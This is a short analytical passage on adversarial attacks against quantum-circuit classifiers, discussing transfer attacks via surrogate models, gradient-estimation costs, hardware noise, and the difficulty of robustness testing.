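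Even for those circuits, a transfer attack avoids the runs needed to estimate the circuit's gradient, because it uses only the surrogate's gradient. An attack using a surrogate with an alignment of 0.18 would match the white-box attack in the example above, which would use more than a million runs on a circuit with 784 features. This doesn't show that an attacker could find such a surrogate, but it may be possible even if the circuit is hard to simulate, because the surrogate only needs to resemble the trained circuit near the inputs under attack.

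Li and colleagues leave transfer attacks to future work. None of the hardware experiments described here used perturbations generated on an ordinary classical network, so the combined loss in attack success from classical network to simulated circuit and from simulation to hardware is unknown. It could be larger than the separate results for each step suggest, because an imperfectly aligned perturbation may push an input only just across the simulated classifier's decision boundary, where hardware errors can easily push it back.

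The measurements needed to estimate gradients also make robustness harder to test. For a circuit that nobody can simulate, a defender running a white-box test would need as many of these measurements as the attacker.
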